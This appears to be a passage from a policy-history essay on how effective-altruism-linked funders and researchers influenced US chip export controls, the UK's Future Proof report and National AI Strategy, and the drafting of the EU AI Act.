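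### The influence of one donor

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks (summarised in Fortune, 2023). Critics feared that the fellows would draw attention away from more immediate problems and towards AI's long-term risks. Many of the placements came through the Horizon Institute, whose co-founder and director, Remco Zwetsloot, had worked at CSET.

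The case against the network is stronger when CSET is included. Dustin Moskovitz's fortune paid for most of CSET, whose staff went on to help make AI policy in the White House. Moskovitz also invested in Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic benefits if its Chinese competitors cannot buy the best chips, and in 2025 it urged the Trump administration to keep the chip controls. This is a problem even if nobody gave or took an order, because a donor who decides which experts have jobs has already influenced which experts a new president can hire.

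Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, made the accusation more bluntly in letters to federal agencies in 2024. He wrote that there were reasonable concerns that borrowed experts were shaping policy to benefit "their organizations' funders and not the American people", and he named Moskovitz.

Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had complied with the law and the ethics rules, and that in government he had "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". He added that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. Zwetsloot described Horizon to The Chronicle of Philanthropy as a way to bring technical expertise to a government that lacked it.

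The dates are a better defence than either reply, because Khan and Buchanan were arguing for the importance of chips in 2019 and 2020, before Anthropic existed, so they can't have invented the policy to help it. Open Philanthropy's grantees also ended up promoting the pursuit of superiority that it had warned against, which wouldn't have happened if it had been dictating policy. The Examiner conceded that donors often support people who already agree with them.

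But none of this addresses the complaint that experts with other views don't get hired because they never found a funder. Following the ethics rules shows only that an official did not take instructions. The complaint is also stronger for the congressional fellows than for Buchanan, because an outside donor was paying their salaries, while the government reimbursed his.

Moskovitz moved his stake in Anthropic, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity in 2025 to avoid the appearance of a conflict. He no longer stands to profit personally, though the charity would still have more to give away if Anthropic did well.

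### After the White House

Matheny left the White House in June 2022 and in July became chief executive of the RAND Corporation, a large policy research organisation, a post he still held in April 2026. Open Philanthropy funded his work there too. In April 2023 it gave RAND $5.5 million to spend at Matheny's discretion, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*, and it later added $2.5 million. He used the money for a research fund and another programme to train people in technology policy.

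Chhabra rose to Matheny's old position as coordinator for technology and national security. He is now head of national security policy at Anthropic and a visiting fellow at the Hoover Institution, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Tarun Chhabra Bio* (2026). This is awkward for anyone defending the network, because he helped design the controls and now argues for them while working for a company that gains from them. He held the same views in government, so the job does not explain his opinion, but it gives him a financial interest in it.

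Buchanan is an assistant professor at Johns Hopkins University, and his profile at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, *Ben Buchanan*, lists no job at an AI company. Khan is a fellow at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. CSET still publishes reports, including one in January 2026 on companies using AI to speed up AI research.

The chip controls have been less successful. Nvidia responded to the 2022 rules by selling China slightly slower chips, which the Commerce Department found were nearly as good for training AI. CSIS (2025), another Washington think tank, recounts how the government closed that loophole in October 2023 and tightened the rules again in December 2024 and January 2025. Buchanan has said he would have used the 2023 chip limits from the start and been more aggressive on equipment. His interviewer noted that China's imports of chipmaking equipment had doubled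 after the controls began. This is a serious disappointment because CSET's original plan centred on equipment.

Expectations have fallen too. Khan and Flynn thought that without foreign equipment China would find it nearly impossible to maintain advanced factories "for the foreseeable future". By 2025 Chhabra saw almost no chance of stopping China from building its own industry, and defended the controls as a way to keep an advantage for the next few years.

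The second Trump administration has been less committed to the export controls. In August 2025 it decided to let Nvidia and AMD sell some advanced AI chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue. CNAS's *Export Controls* (2025) discusses this decision. A former official who served under both Trump and Biden told The Wire China (2025) that "export controls aren't in vogue". The Examiner wrote that Trump rescinded "the rule restricting chip exports", but this probably refers to a separate Biden rule of January 2025 on the worldwide spread of AI chips. Members of Congress from both parties have proposed a law to restrict sales to China, and CSET reports that Bloomberg cited CSET's research in its coverage of the bill.

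## Advice to governments: the Future Proof report and responses to the EU AI Act proposal

While CSET staff were taking jobs in the White House, researchers in Britain tried to persuade governments from outside. In June, *Future Proof* (Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther 2021) recommended ways for the British government to prepare for extreme risks, defined as global threats that could kill a large share of humanity or end its prospects. In August, a group based mainly at Cambridge advised the European Commission on how to improve its proposed AI Act. Jess Whittlestone and Haydn Belfield of CSER worked on both.

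### What Future Proof asked for

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a London think tank that advises the British government, published Future Proof. Toby Ord of FHI wrote it with Angus Mercer and Sophie Dannreuther, who ran CLTR and had both worked in government departments. Eight other researchers contributed. Whittlestone worked on the AI chapter with Markus Anderljung of GovAI and Jade Leung, who worked at OpenAI and sat on CLTR's board. Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund had given CLTR over $2.8 million by June 2022. Open Philanthropy has recommended a grant of £4 million over three years and offered to match up to £3 million from other donors.

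Ord and colleagues used Covid-19 to argue that the government should prepare better for all extreme risks, and do so while the public still remembered the pandemic. Before the pandemic, the National Risk Register, the government's public list of threats, had estimated that a new infectious disease other than flu might kill up to 100 people. The government's pandemic plan assumed flu and did not include a lockdown. The report concentrated on risks from biology and AI because climate change and nuclear weapons already got more attention from policymakers.

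The AI chapter made five recommendations:

- **Track progress** in AI research and its effects on society (£600,000 a year)
- **Place technical experts** in Parliament and the civil service, as the TechCongress scheme does in the United States (£1.5 million a year)
- **Keep AI out of nuclear command**, control and communications, and persuade other countries to do the same (no price given)
- **Stress-test** computer and AI systems throughout their working lives (£200,000 a year)
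- **Change the Ministry of Defence's definition** of lethal autonomous weapons, which was so demanding that no system in development would meet it (no price given)

A separate chapter on research proposed a pool of computing power, costing about £35 million a year, that researchers could use for free to work on AI safety or socially useful applications. Many recent advances in machine learning had needed more computing power than universities could afford.

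The report's priced items total £53.4 million a year, plus a one-off £3 million for a prize to develop software that identifies unknown pathogens in patients' samples. Computing makes up about two thirds of the yearly cost. The three priced items in the AI chapter total only £2.3 million.

Ord and colleagues compared such sums with the more than £300 billion that Covid-19 had cost Britain in 2020. On that figure, the package would pay for itself if it cut the yearly chance of a similar loss by about 0.02 percentage points. That is a small reduction, but they did not estimate how much any of their measures would reduce the risk, so they did not show that the package would achieve it.

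The chapter warned that AI could concentrate power in a few companies and states, but its five AI recommendations all concerned the government's own staff, systems and promises. None would have required an AI company to do anything. This looks a little suspicious because one of the chapter's three contributors worked for an AI company. An innocent explanation is that the government had too few AI experts to regulate the companies well, so hiring some was a sensible first step.

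### The National AI Strategy

Less than four months later, on 22 September 2021, the UK Government published its ten-year plan for AI, the *National AI Strategy*. It is mostly about growth, skills and investment, but near the end it states that the government takes seriously the long-term risk of "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", meaning AGI whose goals conflict with human goals.

Several of the strategy's promises resemble Future Proof's recommendations. The government said it would monitor AI progress more precisely, evaluate its own technical expertise and review the country's computing needs. It also said it would work with security officials and leading researchers on preventing catastrophic risks. These promises were weaker than what Future Proof recommended, because evaluating expertise and reviewing computing needs do not commit the government to hiring experts or buying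 computing power.

Some people in effective altruism credited Future Proof with the passage on artificial general intelligence. CSER (2022) reported more cautiously that the report had been well received "at the highest levels". In their joint statement on the strategy, Ord and Ó hÉigeartaigh did not claim credit. They praised the government's commitments and asked it to fund them.

The strategy itself does not support the stronger claim. None of its 54 footnotes cites Future Proof. Its sources for the worry about advanced AI are a magazine article, a book by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and a paper from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. The strategy credits the AI Council, a group of outside experts whose January 2021 roadmap had called for a national strategy. Minutes of the AI Council (2021) show that officials were gathering evidence in March, before Future Proof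 came out.

Future Proof could have influenced the government without being cited. Much of CLTR's work consists of workshops and briefings for officials, and Ord had already advised the Prime Minister's Office and the Cabinet Office. I can only guess roughly at the report's effect, but it plausibly strengthened a case that some officials already accepted.

The strategy does cite the same people in one footnote, which uses GovAI's survey to show that Britain was the second most likely destination for AI researchers who move abroad. This is a clearer sign of influence than any that Future Proof left, but it supported a point about attracting talent and had nothing to do with extreme risks.

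### Computing, experts and weapons

The money for computing came later. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) submitted evidence to the government's computing review in August 2022, according to its *Our Work*. In November 2023 the government announced £300 million for the AI Research Resource, which gives researchers access to supercomputers in Bristol and Cambridge. This was enough to fund the computing pool proposed in Future Proof for more than eight years. But by then ChatGPT had come out, and many governments wanted AI chips. The United States had also been studying a similar scheme before Future Proof appeared, as Ord and colleagues had pointed out.

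In an August 2023 paper for CLTR and a research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, Whittlestone and four co-authors still thought Britain was "inadequately resilient" to the risks from AI (Janjeva, Mulani and colleagues, 2023). That November the government hosted an international AI Safety Summit and set up the AI Safety Institute, which it renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025. In a briefing, GovAI and the London think tank Demos (2024) said Britain's next step was to implement its own concrete policies.

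The UK AI Security Institute employs technical experts inside government and tests advanced models, so it does much of what the first two AI recommendations called for, on a far larger scale. It also funds outside research, and in one round of grants it chose 20 projects from over 300 applications. Leung, who contributed to Future Proof, became the institute's chief technology officer and so ended up doing something close to what the report had recommended. The report's proposal for £2.1 million a year of monitoring and placements probably didn't lead to the institute, since ChatGPT had just made ministers worry about the same subject.

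The government did less to meet the two defence requests. In 2022 the Ministry of Defence promised that humans would keep political control of Britain's nuclear weapons whatever AI it used in its strategic systems. This leaves room for AI in nuclear command, which Future Proof recommended ruling out. In December 2023 a House of Lords committee was still urging the government to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons.

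### The Resilience Framework

Future Proof's second most expensive proposal, after computing, was a new risk management system costing £8.3 million a year. The system was based on the "three lines of defence" model used in industry. Government departments would be responsible for particular risks, and a central office under a Chief Risk Officer would check their plans and hold ministers to account. An independent institute would audit the whole system and answer to Parliament.

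The early signs were good. CSER reported that the government had highlighted the centre's work when asking for evidence on a national resilience strategy, and that the centre's director, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, had met the minister in charge, Penny Mordaunt. In July 2021 Mordaunt spoke of the need to understand "the prospects of humanity against AI", among other threats.

The UK Government published the resulting Resilience Framework in December 2022. It created a Head of Resilience and promised that every risk, including catastrophic ones, would have a clear owner in government. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) welcomed this in its *Response to the UK Government’s National Resilience Framework*, but noted that the framework mentioned neither a Chief Risk Officer nor the three lines of defence. CLTR also wanted more on AI. The government had extended its main risk assessment from two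 years ahead to five for some risks, but CLTR thought slow-building catastrophic risks needed 15 to 25 years.

Ministers credited other sources. Oliver Dowden (2022), who published the framework, traced it to the Integrated Review, a defence and foreign policy plan published in March 2021, three months before Future Proof. In a January 2023 debate recorded in Hansard's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report)* (2023), the minister Baroness Neville-Rolfe said that a House of Lords committee and the Royal Academy of Engineering had informed the changes to the risk assessment. She also confirmed that the government had decided against creating the new preparedness body that the committee had recommended.

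The Lords committee was not a wholly separate influence, however. Neville-Rolfe described its report as "fathered—or perhaps grandfathered" by Lord Rees, a co-founder of CSER. Whittlestone and other CSER researchers had given the committee written evidence. Rees and two other peers who took part in the debate, Lord Browne and Lord Harris, had endorsed Future Proof. The same ideas could therefore have reached ministers by several routes, so it is hard to assign credit with much confidence.

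The government accepted new posts and clearer responsibilities, but it did not set up the proposed independent institute, which could have criticised it in public. The work on responsibilities has continued, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience later praised a programme to decide who is responsible for complex and catastrophic risks.

### The EU proposal and its critics

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The draft sorted AI systems by their use. It banned a few uses, such as live facial recognition by police in public places, with exceptions. It allowed high-risk uses if companies met requirements such as those on data, documentation and human oversight. Annex III listed these uses under eight areas, including education, hiring and policing. For some other systems, such as chatbots, companies only had to make clear that people were dealing with a machine, and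 most AI had no new duties. The draft also had no duties specifically for general-purpose systems. A language model that could help with hiring, teaching and police work did not fit the scheme because it had no single intended use.

The Commission asked for comments and received 304 responses by the 6 August deadline, according to the legal news site JD Supra. One was *Submission of Feedback to the European Commission's Proposal for a Regulation* by Clarke, Whittlestone and colleagues (2021), six researchers at Cambridge and the Polytechnic University of Valencia. They supported the Commission's approach but doubted that the law could keep up with the technology.

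Under Article 7 of the draft, the Commission could add a high-risk use to Annex III only if the use fell within one of the eight areas and was at least as dangerous to health, safety or fundamental rights as those already listed. Clarke and colleagues wanted to loosen both conditions. They gave the example of a digital assistant that offers medical, legal or financial advice, which did not seem to fit any of the areas. Such an assistant could also steer millions of people towards certain products or ideologies. This might affect each person too little to notice but still have a large effect on markets or democracy, so they asked the Commission to count harm to society too.

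They also noted that the draft did not make clear who would be responsible when a company adapted a general-purpose system such as OpenAI's GPT-3 for a high-risk use. OpenAI and the company adapting its model might each have said that the duties fell on the other. Clarke and colleagues urged the Commission to settle this before such systems dominated the market. This now looks like their most farsighted recommendation, since ChatGPT was still more than a year away.

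Another worry was that companies would play down their use of AI. A company could use a system to discover a decision rule, delete the system and have its staff apply the rule. Clarke and colleagues thought the same duties should still apply, but admitted that regulators would find it hard to tell what had happened.

The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* (2021) made a similar case for covering AI's future risks. The institute, an American nonprofit that Tallinn co-founded, pointed out that GPT-3 often linked Muslims with violence. A company that built a product on the model could pass this bias on to its customers.

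EPIC (2021), an American privacy group, wanted a complete ban on emotion recognition and asked that data protection authorities approve assessments of AI systems before anyone used the systems. EDRi (2021), a European network of digital rights groups, also questioned whether the draft protected fundamental rights well enough.

Industry groups mostly wanted a narrower and clearer law. In the European AI Forum's *Feedback to the European Commission’s regulation proposal on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), seven national AI associations complained that the definition of AI could cover "almost any existing and future software". A month after the consultation closed, DOT Europe (2021), which represents large internet companies, asked for "clearer and more focused definitions".

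But industry and its critics agreed on some points. The seven associations also wanted stricter limits on biometric surveillance, and like the Cambridge group, they noticed that a company could escape the rules by doing the same thing without using anything the law defined as AI.

### The Cambridge requests in the final Act

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, with mixed results for the Cambridge group.

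| Request in 2021 | The Act as adopted in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Let the Commission add high-risk uses in new areas | No. Article 7 still limits it to the areas in Annex III |
| Count harm to society when adding high-risk uses | No, although the rules for the most powerful general-purpose models do cover it |
| Settle who is responsible for general-purpose systems | Largely. Developers of the underlying models have their own duties |
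| Stop companies playing down AI's role in decisions | No |
| Let the AI Board propose changes to the high-risk list | Yes, as recommendations |
| Schedule regular reviews | Yes. The Commission reviews the high-risk list every year |
| Give people more ways to complain | Yes. Anyone can complain to a national regulator |
| Keep a European database of AI safety incidents | No. Companies must report serious incidents, as the draft already required |
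| Let the Commission update what companies enter in the public database | No |

The final Act arguably went the other way on the role of AI in decisions. Article 6 lets a company treat some systems in the Annex III areas as not high-risk if they do not materially influence decisions. The company makes this assessment itself but must document it. Companies therefore have a new reason to understate what their software does.

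The chapter on general-purpose AI goes further than the submission did. All developers of these models must give information to companies that build on them and publish a summary of their training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Its developer must then test it against deliberate attacks, find and reduce risks, and report serious incidents. Systemic risk includes harm to "society as a whole", so the law does cover the Cambridge group's point about societal harm, but in a different part. Clarke and colleagues had also suggested that companies might enter a model's size and training computation in the public database. The Act requires developers to record both for regulators instead.

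ChatGPT had a lot to do with the debate over general-purpose AI, but the debate began before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The Future of Life Institute's *Recommendations for a Future-Proof AI Act* (March 2022) put general-purpose systems first. By June, a compromise text had an article on them. In an opinion piece, Shrishak and Uuk (2022), the latter of whom worked for the institute, argued that the text still failed to deal with the harms.

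In August the Future of Life Institute (2022) repeated an argument from ALLAI, a group that promotes responsible AI. If developers of general-purpose systems had no duties, the whole burden would fall on the companies using those systems, and small businesses might be unable to cope. This was a clever argument to make in Brussels, because it presented more regulation of large developers as help for European start-ups. Time later reported that OpenAI, by contrast, had told EU officials in 2022 that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 should not count as high-risk in themselves.

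After ChatGPT's release, general-purpose AI became a main subject of the negotiations. Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act*, compared fitting it into the Act to forcing "a square peg into a round hole", because the Commission had designed the law around specific uses. ChatGPT probably explains why the final rules were so strong. The researchers deserve some credit for the fact that legislators had an article to strengthen, and the Future of Life Institute deserves more of it than the Cambridge group because it kept campaigning after the consultation closed.

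The other groups got part of what they wanted. The Act bans emotion recognition at work and in schools, except for medical or safety reasons, which is well short of the complete ban EPIC asked for. The EU also rewrote the definition of AI and dropped the annex of techniques that had made it so broad.

The duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine their developers in August 2026. Most of the high-risk rules were also originally due to apply in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying those for Annex III uses until as late as December 2027. General-purpose models, which the 2021 draft did not address, came under the Act at least a year before most of the high-risk uses it was written to regulate.
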